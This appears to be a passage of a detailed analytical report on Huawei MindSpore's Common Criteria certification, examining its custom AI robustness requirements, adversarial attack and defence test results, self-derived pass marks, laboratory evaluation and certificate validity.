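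Huawei did not have to give a better reason. Under the Common Criteria handbook, any explanation is acceptable if it is coherent and does not obviously conflict with the rest of the security target. The handbook's example of a conflict is a security target that describes very capable attackers but specifies a vulnerability analysis too weak to cover them. Huawei's document is unlikely to have this conflict because it does not describe how capable the attackers are.

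The phrase about the security-aware developer matters more than the reasoning around it. Huawei means a developer who can pick a suitable attack, set a sensible perturbation budget and notice when a test result looks too good. Huawei did not judge the level appropriate for developers who hoped the certificate would spare them these decisions.

### Class FAI and its blanks

The functional requirements in a security target normally come from the standard's own catalogue. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Common Criteria Quick Reference Card* lists eleven classes of them for version 3.1 of the standard. BSI's *BS ISO IEC 15408 2 2005* (2005), a British edition of the catalogue, gives the full names of the same eleven, including security audit, cryptographic support, identification and authentication, and privacy. None deals with AI. A writer could use them to require that a product lock out a user after several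 wrong passwords, but hardly to require that an image classifier resist altered images.

The Common Criteria standard lets authors write their own requirements, called extended components, when its catalogue cannot express an objective or can express it only with great difficulty. Evaluators check that the existing components could not clearly express the same thing, though they need not search every possible combination. They also check that each new component is "measurable and objective", so that someone can show whether a product meets it. According to the Common Criteria handbook, no formal method exists to prove this, and evaluators should use the existing components as a model. A new component that passes these checks has the same standing as one from the catalogue.

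Huawei defined a new class, FAI, for artificial intelligence, with one family for attacks on deep-learning models and one for defences. The introductions to both families say that an attacker may target the model's accuracy, the privacy of its training data or the secrecy of the model itself. Only accuracy has components, FAI_DLA.1 for attacks and FAI_DLD.1 for defences.

Each component is two sentences with blanks. In FAI_DLA.1, the first sentence requires the product to implement an attack and leaves blanks for the technique, the types of network it applies to, and what the attacker must know or have access to. The second requires the attack to lower the model's accuracy, with a blank for the measure. FAI_DLD.1 has the same structure for defences, except that the author may enter "any necessary technique" instead of naming one.

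The Common Criteria standard calls such a blank an assignment, and whoever writes a security target has to fill in every one. FAI does not limit what the writer may enter as the measure of accuracy. A protection profile, which a group of users might write, can narrow a blank or leave it open. In the standard's example, which concerns failed logins, a profile allows only a whole number between 4 and 9. Buyers could likewise write a profile for AI frameworks that required a minimum robust accuracy against a named attack. The MindSpore security target follows no protection profile, so Huawei chose what to enter in every blank.

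The security target names only Huawei as its author, but SGS Brightsight, the laboratory that did the evaluation, may have helped write it. In a Chinese-language account, MindSpore described drawing up the security target for AI frameworks together with the laboratory. MindSpore's announcement of the EAL2 certificate called it the first Common Criteria certification of an AI framework anywhere. Someone had to write the first requirements of this kind, and a laboratory knows what it can test. Still, on MindSpore's account, the company that wanted the certificate and the laboratory that would evaluate the product shaped the requirements.

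The components also have no blanks for the dataset, the perturbation budget, or the number of steps or queries the attacker may use, all of which a robustness claim needs. Huawei supplies a dataset for every result and lists settings under the heading "prerequisites", but it does not treat all attacks alike, and the template does not require it to.

### The eleven attacks

Huawei uses the attack component twice, once for white-box attacks and once for black-box attacks. A white-box attacker must know the model's parameters and have an approximation of the loss function. The black-box case requires that "the logits of samples can be predicted", which apparently means that the attacker can obtain the logits, the raw scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. At least two of the six black-box attacks need less than this. HopSkipJump uses only the model's final decision,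 and Huawei ran the evolution-strategy attack in a mode called "label only".

The tests use two networks. LeNet5 is a small, old design for recognising handwritten digits, and ResNet50 is a much larger network with fifty layers. Without an attack, LeNet5 correctly classified 98.73% of MNIST images, and ResNet50 correctly classified 94.93% of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy after each attack and, in brackets, the threshold that accuracy must fall below in a repeated test for the attack to pass.

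| Attack | Access | Main settings stated | LeNet5 on MNIST | ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | White-box | ε = 0.2 (LeNet5), 8/255 (ResNet50) | 37.66% (50.13%) | 15.98% (32.78%) |
| JSMA | White-box | 100 iterations, theta 1.0 | 14.50% (31.60%) | – |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | White-box | Learning rate 0.005 | 0.00% (20.00%) | 64.38% (71.50%) |
| DeepFool | White-box | Overshoot 0.03 | 30.81% (44.65%) | 20.47% (36.38%) |
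| Projected gradient descent | White-box | ε = 0.2 or 8/255, 5 steps of 0.1 or 4/255 | 11.52% (29.21%) | 0.00% (20.00%) |
| Genetic | Black-box | Step size 0.3, 100 steps | 10.68% (28.54%) | – |
| Particle swarm | Black-box | Step size 0.3 (LeNet5), 0.5 (ResNet50) | 7.86% (26.29%) | 23.60% (38.88%) |
| HopSkipJump | Black-box | Gamma 1.0 | 11.25% (29.00%) | – |
| Natural evolution strategy | Black-box | ε = 0.5, 1,000 queries | 11.44% (29.15%) | – |
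| Pointwise | Black-box | 15 search and 100 other iterations | 7.28% (25.83%) | 8.13% (26.50%) |
| Salt and pepper | Black-box | 100 iterations | 3.18% (22.54%) | 9.62% (27.69%) |

Huawei tested four of the eleven attacks only on the digit network, so there are eighteen results in all. It cites the research paper behind each attack except salt and pepper, which it describes only briefly as scattering noise over the image and reducing the amount over successive iterations.

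Huawei calculates the pass marks from its own results. If x is the accuracy that remained after the attack in its test, the mark is

x + 0.2 × (1 − x)

Under the gradient-sign attack, the digit network classified 37.66% of the images correctly (x = 0.3766) and got 62.34% wrong. Adding a fifth of the wrong share to x gives a threshold of 0.3766 + 0.1247 = 0.5013. If someone repeats the test with the same settings and the network classifies fewer than 50.13% of the images correctly, the attack counts as "effective".

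Subtracting the mark from 1 gives 0.8 × (1 − x), so a repeated attack has to produce more than 80% of the errors that Huawei recorded. Projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled ResNet50 on every image, so a repeat of that attack would still pass if the model classified 19% of the images correctly. A developer who relied on such a weakened version would overestimate the classifier's robustness.

### Attacks without a stated limit

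The table gives a perturbation budget (ε) for only three of the eleven attacks: gradient sign, PGD and the evolution strategy, which is the only black-box attack of the three. Thirteen of the eighteen results have none. Step sizes and numbers of iterations affect how far an attack can go, but they do not show how much the altered images differed from the originals.

Some of the gaps have a technical excuse. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a small change that makes the model err, without a preset budget for the size of that change. Researchers who use such attacks can still report the average size of the changes, or count only those below a certain size, but Huawei does neither.

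The omission matters because Huawei describes the attack module as one that modifies the input "slightly", so that a human can still judge it correctly. The pass marks measure only the model's accuracy, so a function that replaced every picture with random noise would lower accuracy enough to meet most of them.

The one black-box budget, an ε of 0.5, makes the result hard to interpret. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it allows an attack to turn every digit grey, after which a classifier can be right only about one time in ten. The evolution strategy reduced LeNet5's accuracy to 11.44%. Huawei does not give the pixel scale for the digits, although its figure of 8/255 for the photographs suggests a scale from 0 to 1 there. The low accuracy may reflect a good attack within tight query limits, or just the generous budget.

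The Carlini-Wagner result on ResNet50 has the opposite problem. The attack left 64.38% of the images correctly classified, while PGD, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, left none, so the network was evidently not robust. Carlini-Wagner has no limit on the size of the change, so it always has some way to succeed, since it could in principle turn a picture of a frog into one of a truck. Most likely, the search stopped too early on about two thirds of the images. Huawei states only the attack's learning rate, which governs the size of each search step, and with the same learning rate the attack defeated the digit network completely.

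This attack on ResNet50 passes under the formula at anything below 71.50%. A developer who tested a photo classifier with it, using the same settings, might well conclude that the classifier was fairly robust. A security-aware developer would also run PGD and see that it was not. But the document labels both attacks effective, and only the two figures indicate that one is a much poorer test of this network.

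### The two defences

Both defences are forms of adversarial training. The first, which Huawei calls natural adversarial defence, trains the model on examples from the gradient-sign attack. The second, projected adversarial defence, uses examples from PGD. Huawei trained with each defence for five epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 images.

A defence has two pass marks, one for altered images and one for unaltered images, and a repeated test must exceed both. Each mark is 0.8 times Huawei's own result. For example, the hardened ResNet50 model scored 0.4355 under PGD, so its pass mark for altered images is 0.8 × 0.4355 = 0.3484. The table gives the marks in brackets.

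| Defence | Network | Under attack, before | Under attack, after | Unaltered images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (gradient sign, ε = 0.2) | LeNet5 | 37.66% | 93.51% (74.81%) | 98.35% (78.68%) |
| Natural (gradient sign, ε = 8/255) | ResNet50 | 15.98% | 60.41% (48.33%) | 85.62% (68.45%) |
| Projected (PGD, ε = 0.2) | LeNet5 | 11.52% | 93.93% (75.14%) | 97.86% (78.29%) |
| Projected (PGD, ε = 8/255) | ResNet50 | 0.00% | 43.55% (34.84%) | 83.49% (66.79%) |

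Both defences appear excellent on digits, though the test was fairly weak. Huawei's PGD attack used five steps and an ε of 0.2, far fewer steps and a smaller budget than Mądry and colleagues used on digits. On photographs, the gains are smaller and accuracy on unaltered images falls more. Training against PGD raised ResNet50's accuracy under that attack from zero to 43.55%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.93% to 83.49%.

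Huawei does not say whether it generated new adversarial examples against the hardened models or reused those it had made against the originals. This choice can greatly affect the score. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 86% on examples made against an ordinarily trained copy, but 50% on examples made against the model itself. Huawei's 43.55% is much closer to 50%, which suggests that it used new examples, at least for the photographs.

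Each defence was tested only against the attack used to train it. The table has no result for a model trained on gradient-sign attacks and tested against PGD, although Mądry and colleagues had found that such training fails against PGD when the training budget is large. The document also gives no hardened model's score against any of the other nine attacks. This evidence is narrower than the stated threat, which covers any evasion attack that a person would not notice, and the objective, which refers to adversarial attacks in general.

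### What the pass marks measure

Every pass mark is calculated from Huawei's own result, so an exact repetition of that result always passes, however good or bad it was. If the result is x, it is smaller than x + 0.2 × (1 − x) whenever x is below 1, and larger than 0.8x whenever x is above 0.

If Huawei had shipped an attack that had no effect on ResNet50, accuracy after the attack would have stayed at 0.9493, and the formula would have set the mark at 0.9493 + 0.2 × 0.0507 = 0.9594. A laboratory that repeated the test would have measured 0.9493 again, which is below the mark, and recorded the attack as effective. Likewise, a defence that left a model with 5% accuracy under attack would have passed, because its mark would have been 4%.

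Huawei did not do this. Most of its attacks clearly work, and both defences help against the attacks they train on. But the reader learns this from the results, not from the fact that the product passed. The pass marks test whether the delivered software reproduces Huawei's results within a margin, not whether those results are good enough for some purpose.

Repeatability is still worth testing. If a sign in the gradient-sign attack had been reversed after Huawei recorded its results, LeNet5 would have scored far above the 50.13% mark, revealing the fault. A damaged package or a processor that computed gradients wrongly could show up in the same way. Software engineers call this a regression test. According to Brown, the laboratory repeated all of Huawei's test cases, so an outside party has made this check.

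Some margin is also necessary because training and several of the attacks involve random choices, so two runs will not produce exactly the same figures. But Huawei does not explain why the margin should be a fifth. Only three attack figures differ between the security targets for versions 1.2 and 1.9, none by more than about 1.1 percentage points, while the margins for those three results in 2024 ranged from 15 to 18 points. The margins for the defences are wide too. A hardened ResNet50 could misclassify almost a third of ordinary photographs and almost two thirds of adversarial ones and still pass. A hardened LeNet5 could pass while misclassifying more than one in five unaltered digits.

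Huawei notes before each set of requirements that the metrics refer to effects on standardised datasets and networks, and calls this "a common practice within academia and the industry for framework products". This is a fair defence of the choice of test material, because the provider of a framework cannot test its customers' models. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are free to download, many researchers have published results on them, and anyone with the evaluated packages can try to reproduce Huawei's numbers. A private dataset of traffic signs might have been more realistic, but outsiders could not have checked the results.

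The note does not, however, deal with the pass marks. Researchers who use a standard dataset normally compare their results with other people's on the same data, but Huawei compares its result only with its own. For the photographs, Huawei's result can be compared with that of Mądry and colleagues, who used the same budget of 8/255 in 2017. Their hardened model scored 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 87.3% on unaltered images. Huawei's scored 43.55% under five steps, which should be a slightly easier test, and 83.49% on unaltered images. The networks and the length of training differed, so the gap does not prove that MindArmour's training routine is faulty. Still, Huawei's result is somewhat below what researchers had published seven years before the certificate, and the pass mark of 34.84% is well below it.

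Huawei could have based its pass marks on such published results, or on results from another library's implementation of the same attack on the same network. Either would have tested whether its tools are as good as other people's. A fixed minimum would be harder to justify. Experts have not agreed how much robust accuracy is enough, and a minimum for CIFAR-10 would not apply to traffic signs, where the images, the number of classes and the consequences of a mistake are different. Developers therefore have to set the minimum for their own classifier.

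## How the laboratory evaluated MindSpore and what the certificates cover

SGS Brightsight evaluated MindSpore 1.2 at EAL2 for a certificate issued in April 2022, and MindSpore 1.9 at EAL4 for one issued in April 2024. Each time it repeated all of Huawei's tests, added some of its own and found no exploitable vulnerability. For the higher level, Huawei had to show the laboratory much more about how it designs and builds the software. But the published robustness figures hardly changed, and the two certification reports describe the testing in almost the same words.

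### What EAL2 and EAL4 require

The Common Criteria standard calls EAL2 "structurally tested". The developer provides design information and test results, but should not have to do more than is already good commercial practice. The level suits buyers who want low to moderate assurance about a product whose full development records are hard to get. EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", is meant to give moderate to high assurance about ordinary commercial products. According to the standard, it is the highest level that a developer can probably afford for an existing product. This may explain Huawei's choice better than the sentence in its security target does.

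| Subject | EAL2 | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Description focused on those that enforce security | Complete description |
| Design | Basic design | Design broken down into modules |
| Source code | Not required | Developer supplies it for all security functions; evaluators study a part |
| Developer's tests | Evidence of what the tests cover | Analysis of what the tests cover, plus tests based on the design |
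| Evaluators' tests | Repeat a sample and add their own | The same |
| Vulnerability analysis | Attackers with "basic" potential | Attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential |
| Development sites | No requirement | Security measures where the developer works |
| Version control | Developer uses a system for it | Partly automated, with rules for accepting changes and tracking problems |

These definitions come from the 2022 edition of the standard. The laboratory used the 2017 revision, which builds both levels from the same components.

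MindSpore's source code is open, so anyone can read it, but EAL4 requires the evaluators to study at least part of the code for the security functions. A careful reader might find errors such as a reversed sign in the code for an attack or a skipped projection step. Brown does not record which parts the evaluators read.

Attack potential measures the time, skill, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attack takes. Enhanced-basic is one step above basic, and EAL5 requires the next step, moderate. Huawei did not describe how capable its attackers are, so the assurance level sets the standard by default. The scale is awkward to apply to evasion attacks because stealing a model's parameters may be very hard, but an attacker who has them needs only free software and modest skill to run projected gradient descent (PGD).

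EAL4 also covers the security of the developer's workplaces. Auditors might check, for instance, who can enter a building or change the code. For version 1.9, the laboratory relied on three existing site audit reports. Reusing reports lets a company with many certified products avoid repeated inspections of the same offices. Brown does not say where or when the audits took place. The project also invites contributions from outside volunteers, whose computers an audit of Huawei's offices cannot cover. Huawei's procedure for accepting changes is the safeguard for their code, and EAL4 examines that procedure separately.

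### The duty to handle reports of flaws

The plus sign in "EAL2+" and "EAL4+" stands for an added component, ALC_FLR.2. None of the seven levels includes rules for dealing with flaws after a product's release, so a developer has to add such rules separately. The US body that runs the American Common Criteria scheme sets out the wording in the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Assurance Package for Flaw Remediation* (2024). The component obliges Huawei to have procedures for four things:

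- receiving reports of suspected flaws from users, and telling users how to send them
- tracking every reported flaw in each release, with its nature, its effect and the progress towards a correction
- correcting reported flaws and giving users the corrections or advice
- guarding against corrections that introduce new flaws

The next component up, ALC_FLR.3, also requires a timely response and automatic notices to registered users. Huawei did not claim it, so neither certificate commits the company to respond quickly. Under ALC_FLR.2, the evaluators must confirm that the written procedures contain everything they should, but they do not have to watch Huawei correct a flaw.

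ICCC's *The Rise of Flaw Remediation* (2026), the announcement of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, reports that nearly half of all security targets on the official portal make claims of this kind. It adds that such claims grew by about 80% between 2021 and 2025.

The evaluated security functions are the attacks and defences in the MindArmour robustness toolbox, so a bug that makes an attack too weak is arguably a security flaw, which the component would require Huawei to track and correct. But MindSpore's security team scores flaws by their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the same bug could score zero under that method.

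### What the laboratory tested

Huawei wrote test cases for every functional requirement and for the programming interfaces, with scripts to run them. According to *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022), the laboratory repeated all of these tests. It did so again for version 1.9, although both levels require only a sample. The repeated tests are the part of the evaluation most directly relevant to Huawei's published figures, but a test could produce a result far from those figures and still pass.

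The evaluators also wrote their own test cases. Some checked that they had the right version of the product. Others tried adversarial examples generated by MindSpore on other AI models, as an attacker with a substitute model would. These tests covered something new, since Huawei's tables contain no results of this kind. Brown writes that the tests gave the expected results, but the security target sets no requirement for how well examples should transfer to other models, so readers have no published standard for what the evaluators expected.

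In the penetration test, the evaluators attacked models hardened with MindSpore, using adversarial examples from other AI frameworks. This was sensible because Huawei had tested each defence only against MindArmour's own version of the attack used in training. If MindArmour's PGD contained an error, the training and the test would share it, and a weak model could look robust. An attack from another framework would probably not contain the same error.

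How hard this test was depends on how the evaluators made the examples. They may have rebuilt the hardened network in another framework, copied its parameters and attacked it with full knowledge, or they may have attacked a different network and reused the altered images. Reused images are usually a much weaker test, as Mądry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. The short description in both certification reports fits either method.

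Both reports give the total test effort as six weeks, all spent on "logical" tests, meaning tests of the software rather than attempts at physical tampering. It is unclear whether the six weeks include repeating Huawei's tests, which would have left the laboratory less time for its own attacks. The total is the same at both levels, although EAL4 requires resistance to more capable attackers.

Brown and colleagues add that the laboratory tested version 1.2 in one configuration and treated it as representative of all the others, reasoning that the packages differ only in how the installer adapts them to each platform. This is plausible for MindArmour, which Huawei supplies as a single package for every platform in version 1.9. The reasoning applies less clearly to MindSpore itself, which computes the gradients, because Huawei's Ascend processors, NVIDIA's graphics processors and ordinary processors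 need different low-level code. Rounding differences would hardly matter with such wide pass marks, but a fault in the code for one type of processor could. For version 1.9, Brown lists the software versions tested but not the hardware.

### What "no exploitable vulnerabilities" means

By Huawei's own figures, PGD, an attack included with the product, made the hardened ResNet50 misclassify 56.45% of photographs, so the laboratory's finding cannot mean that hardened models are impossible to fool. More likely, the evaluators judged vulnerabilities against the functional requirements and considered a hardened model sound as long as it stayed above its pass marks. They may also have reasoned that a fooled model is not a weakness of the framework, since the evaluation does not cover individual models. By that reasoning, however, it is hard to see what penetration test result would have counted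 as a failure.

Both reports also state that the evaluators found no threat to the product that the evaluated functions fail to counter. A buyer could easily misread this as protection against every threat. Huawei named only one threat and assumed that training data would be trustworthy, so the evaluators had no reason to look for poisoned data. The sentence is probably standard wording, since the reports also discuss the strength of cryptographic algorithms, which neither evaluated function uses.

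The details that would settle these questions are in the confidential evaluation technical report. Outsiders cannot find out which models and frameworks the laboratory used, which attacks it ran, what perturbation budgets and numbers of steps it allowed, what accuracy it measured, or how close any result came to a pass mark. If the hardened ResNet50 had scored 35% under PGD in Delft instead of Huawei's 43.55%, the public verdict would still have been "Pass".

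### A higher level with almost the same figures

Between the two certificates, Huawei changed three of the eighteen attack results in its security target. All three belong to black-box attacks.

| Attack | Network | Accuracy after attack, 2022 | Accuracy after attack, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | LeNet5 | 8.95% | 7.86% |
| Particle swarm | ResNet50 | 23.75% | 23.60% |
| HopSkipJump | LeNet5 | 12.13% | 11.25% |

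Every other figure, including all the results for the two defences, is identical to the last decimal. This is to be expected for some of the attacks. The two networks' accuracy before any attack is also unchanged, so Huawei probably reused the same saved networks, and a gradient-sign attack on the same network with the same settings should give the same results each time.

Identical results for the defences are harder to explain, because each defence involves training, which normally depends on random choices such as the order of the images. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, so a score of 43.55% on a full test set corresponds to exactly 4,355 images. If a fresh run could end anywhere within half a percentage point of the old result, it would have about 100 possible outcomes, and the chance that all four hardened networks would exactly match their old scores under attack would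 be about 1 in 100 million.

Huawei could have fixed the starting values to remove the randomness, or tested hardened networks saved from 2021. The simplest explanation is that it carried most of the figures over. Huawei notes in the document's change history that it based the new security target on the old one. It also recorded an update in November 2023 to the test results in the section on black-box attacks, but no such update for the white-box attacks or the defences.

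If so, the defence figures published for version 1.9 are measurements of version 1.2. The certificate would still be valid, because the laboratory ran the tests on version 1.9 and the results met the pass marks. But the public documents don't show whether MindSpore became better at hardening models between 2022 and 2024. The higher level reflects a closer examination of the design, the code and the development sites.

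The certification reports also classify the requirements differently. Brown and colleagues called MindSpore 1.2 "CC Part 2 conformant", which means that all its functional requirements come from the standard's catalogue. Huawei had correctly claimed "Part 2 extended" in the security target, because it had written the class FAI itself. Brown used "extended" in 2024. The earlier wording was presumably a slip and does not affect the tests, but it appears in the sentence that states the outcome. A buyer who read only that report would have thought the robustness requirements were part of an international standard.

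### The two patched releases

Huawei submitted a patched release of MindArmour for each evaluation, versions 1.2.1 and 1.9.1. According to MindSpore's *MindArmour 1.9.1 Release Notes*, version 1.2.1 fixed bugs in PGD and JSMA, both white-box attacks. Version 1.9.1 fixed a bug in HopSkipJump and "optimized" the genetic attack. The notes list no other changes for either release, and all four attacks are among the functions in the security target.

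Neither release seems to have reached ordinary users. Both are missing from Safety's *Mindarmour*, a security company's list of the package's published versions, and from MindSpore's later *MindArmour Release Notes*, which skip from 1.9.0 to 2.0.0. The releases are also connected to the evaluation paperwork. On 31 December 2021, about three months before the certificate, Huawei replaced the download link and hash for MindArmour in the first security target. Xiulang Jin, one of the two contributors credited with version 1.9.1, also made the November 2023 update to the black-box results.

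It is reasonable to infer that the evaluation tests exposed these faults and that Huawei made both releases to correct them, but no public document confirms this, and the test results fit the explanation imperfectly. The HopSkipJump result changed, as expected after a repair. However, the particle swarm results also changed, although the notes do not mention that attack, and the genetic attack's result stayed the same despite the optimisation.

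If the inference is right, the evaluations were useful in practice, because they led someone to run the attacks carefully enough to notice faults in them. The fault in PGD could have been the most serious, since one of the two defences trains on PGD examples. The inference would also mean that people who installed the ordinary version 1.9.0 had a faulty HopSkipJump and could have overestimated their models' robustness to it. The notes for version 2.0.0 mention only a check that the MindSpore version is compatible, so a developer who relies on HopSkipJump would need to compare the code to see whether that version includes the correction.

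### Recognition and expiry

TÜV Rheinland Nederland, then the certification body of the Dutch scheme, issued the first certificate. Its *Certificate* (2022) carries a notice that it is "not an endorsement" of the product and gives no warranty. Like the 2024 certificate from TrustCB, it covers one exact version.

International recognition stops at EAL2 with flaw remediation, so outside Europe the 2024 certificate has the same formal standing as the 2022 certificate, but covers a newer version. A separate European agreement, SOG-IS, recognises certificates up to EAL4. Its members include France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The European Union has since introduced its own scheme, EUCC. Buyers outside Europe can still value the code review and site audits, but their governments have not agreed to rely on them.

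The certificate for version 1.2 expires on 4 April 2027. The one for version 1.9 is valid until 15 April 2029, according to sec-certs, a database of Common Criteria certificates. In January 2026, the database listed it as active, with no successor and no maintenance updates. This is weak evidence that no successor existed, because the database finds such links automatically and does not link the certificate to its 2022 predecessor either. Still, no later version of MindSpore appears to have a certificate.

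To certify a new version of MindSpore, Huawei would have to write a new security target that follows a later edition of the standard. Certification bodies stopped accepting most new evaluations under the 2017 revision after 30 June 2024, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by atsec, a company that runs evaluation laboratories.

### The certified version and the current product

The certified version of MindArmour, 1.9.1, had already been superseded when it received its certificate. Version 2.0.0 had come out almost a year earlier, on 24 April 2023, and was still the newest version in Safety's list at the end of 2024. Developers who install MindArmour from the usual public index will normally get version 2.0.0, which no laboratory has evaluated under the Common Criteria. To get the certified version, they need the 1.9.1 file whose hash appears in the security target.

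MindSpore itself has changed much more. By late 2026 it had reached version 2.11.0, and most of that version's release notes cover training large language models such as Qwen and Kimi across many processors. According to the notes, distributed training for static graphs, one of the framework's two ways of running a network, ends in the last quarter of 2026. The MindSpore project stopped releasing MindInsight, the third part of the certified product, as a separate tool after version 2.3, removed its documentation and moved its functions to another program.

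A certificate is valid for five years, so it can outlast support for the software by several years. According to its README file, MindSpore maintains a stable branch for six to twelve months. For up to three months after that, the project can still add corrections to the branch but makes no releases from it, and then the branch is closed to changes.

Huawei must have procedures for correcting reported flaws and informing users, but once a branch has closed, it can only release the correction in a newer version, which the certificate does not cover. Users then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. The corrected version is usually the more secure choice.

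The software that the certified MindSpore packages run on has also aged. The packages' file names show that Huawei built them for Python 3.7, and Huawei lists only Ubuntu 18.04 and Windows 10 as suitable systems for ordinary processors. Python's maintainers stopped issuing security fixes for version 3.7 in June 2023, a month after standard support for Ubuntu 18.04 ended. The certificate assumes that the computers running MindSpore are securely configured, but by April 2024 a developer using the exact certified packages had to meet that assumption with an unsupported version of Python.

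### A precedent without followers so far

Huawei presented the first certificate as a landmark, announcing that MindSpore had "won global recognition in information security" and that the security objectives it had set with SGS Brightsight would provide standards for future evaluations. Huawei also described privacy protection and tools for explaining a model's decisions, and called MindSpore the first "trustworthy AI framework" with such a certificate. The laboratory did not evaluate the privacy functions or the explanation tools, and the requirements did not include trustworthiness in that broad sense.

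Zhang Kaifan, SGS Brightsight's chief operating officer in Asia, acknowledged that the definition of AI products and their security functions was still unsettled. But Zhang said the project had shown that AI frameworks can be certified, and predicted that certification "will be necessary in the future".

The first half of that claim is fair. Before 2022, it was not obvious that anyone could express robustness to adversarial examples as a requirement that a laboratory could test, and the class FAI gives other authors a draft to improve. The prediction that certification will be necessary came from a company that sells evaluations, and events have not yet supported it: more than four years later, no other AI framework appears to have a Common Criteria certificate. Cost may be one reason, since a sponsor pays for an evaluation that covers a single version, and frameworks such as PyTorch release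 several versions a year.

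## Testing the claims again: repeated and stronger attacks

The laboratory's measurements are confidential, so an outsider can check Huawei's robustness figures only by measuring again. A tester would fetch the certified packages, rebuild the network and the data, repeat Huawei's attack to see whether it gives the same figure, and then try stronger attacks on the same model.

Huawei's figure of 43.55% is the one most worth checking. It is the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that the hardened ResNet50 classified correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD), with a perturbation budget (ε) of 8/255 and five steps of 4/255. Repeating the attack would show whether the figure is reproducible, but a stronger attack is needed to find out how robust the model is.

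### What a tester has to fill in

Huawei's website offers the packages together with their hashes, but anyone who could replace a file there could also replace its hash. Comparing the download with the hash in the security target is safer, because other organisations keep copies of that document. Huawei also points users to the source code of the evaluated version, but a package that a tester builds from the unchanged code will usually have a different hash and fail this check.

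For most of the other libraries, Huawei gives only the oldest version that will work, such as SciPy 1.5.2. Two testers following the same list could therefore install different versions.

| What a tester needs | What the security target gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Hashes of the certified packages | Exact versions of most other libraries |
| Data | The names of the datasets | Which test images Huawei used, and how many |
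| Network | The name ResNet50 and its accuracy before the attack | The parameters (weights) and the exact layout |
| Hardening | Five epochs in batches of 32 images | Learning rate, training algorithm and random seed |
| Attack | Budget, step size and number of steps | Starting point and loss function |
| Expected result | Accuracy and pass mark | Variation between repeated runs |

The layout matters because ResNet50 was designed for larger photographs, and programmers adapt its first layers to CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images in different ways. A tester can look up the attack's default settings in the reference manual that Huawei lists for MindArmour 1.9.1, though Huawei may have changed the defaults for its tests.

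The missing parameters are the most serious gap. With Huawei's parameters, a tester could attack the same model, and the likely cause of a different score would be the software or the attack settings. Without them, the tester has to train and harden a new network before attacking it. If the new model scores 38%, the cause could be a faulty package, a different learning rate or chance.

Huawei's report that PGD reduced the unprotected ResNet50's accuracy from 94.93% to zero is easier to check, because almost any ordinarily trained network should fail in the same way. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0.0% at the same budget, though under a stronger set of attacks. If a tester's unprotected network stays accurate under PGD, the attack is probably faulty.

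### Chance and the pass mark

A score from a limited number of images has a sampling error, because another set of images would give a slightly different score. If a model is right on a share p of n images, the standard error is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.4355 and 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.4355 × 0.5645 / 1,000), or about 0.016. Huawei's pass mark of 0.3484 is 0.087 below its own result, so the tolerance is more than five times the standard error. With 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.005 and the tolerance more than 17 times as large. A model could therefore still pass after losing several percentage points of robust accuracy, far more than the choice of images could explain.

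The sample cannot have been exactly 1,000 images, because a score of 0.4355 would mean 435.5 correct answers. The full test set of 10,000 would be consistent with that score.

If the tester uses the same 10,000 images, the choice of images can't affect the difference between the two scores, but randomness in training still can. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), robust accuracy for three training methods that worked at a budget of 8/255 varied by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points across three runs with different random seeds.

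If one run has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. An allowance of twice that would put the pass mark near 42%. This estimate is rough because the networks and attacks were not Huawei's, and a laboratory needs some allowance for different processors. Even so, an allowance of 8.7 points seems hard to justify.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

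A robustness test counts an image as safe if the attack finds no change within the budget that fools the model. The attack may have missed such a change, so the score is an upper limit on the model's real robust accuracy. Adding a second attack, and counting an image as safe only if both fail, can lower the score but never raise it.

The simplest weakness in an attack is using too few steps. Huawei's PGD attack took five steps, each half as large as the whole budget. If the attack started from the unaltered image, each pixel could end only at its original value or at 4/255 or 8/255 above or below it, so the search would be coarse, though it would include the largest changes allowed.

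*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes two published defences that were originally tested with only seven and ten PGD steps. One, a group of networks that vote on the answer, scored 48% with ten steps but zero when Pintor and colleagues ran 100.

An attack can also fail because of rounding. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights of the toy classifier by 100. Its answers stay the same because the sign of the score does not change. But the score for the stop sign rises from 0.5 to 50, and the probability of "stop sign" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. A program that calculates the gradient from the difference between this probability and 1 gets zero for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so the gradient-sign attack does not change the picture, and the classifier looks robust. The earlier change of 0.1 per pixel would still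 fool it, by lowering the score from 50 to −50.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel. When they divided its raw scores by a constant, which left its predictions unchanged, the gradient-based attack PGD began to work. The zero gradients were an example of gradient masking, where a defence hides the direction in which an attack should move but does not remove the adversarial examples.

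### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

In 2020, Tramèr and others circumvented 13 published defences using adaptive attacks, studying each defence and designing an attack to suit it. According to Pintor and colleagues, all 13 had appeared after the publication of guidelines on how to test a defence properly.

One defence that needs testing with an adaptive attack compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Because ordinary gradients cannot pass through the compression step, its designers created attack images using the network without compression, then tried them on the complete system. When Pintor and colleagues tested a version of the defence this way, its accuracy was 74%. It fell to 1% when they attacked the complete system, using an approximation of the compression step that gradients could pass through.

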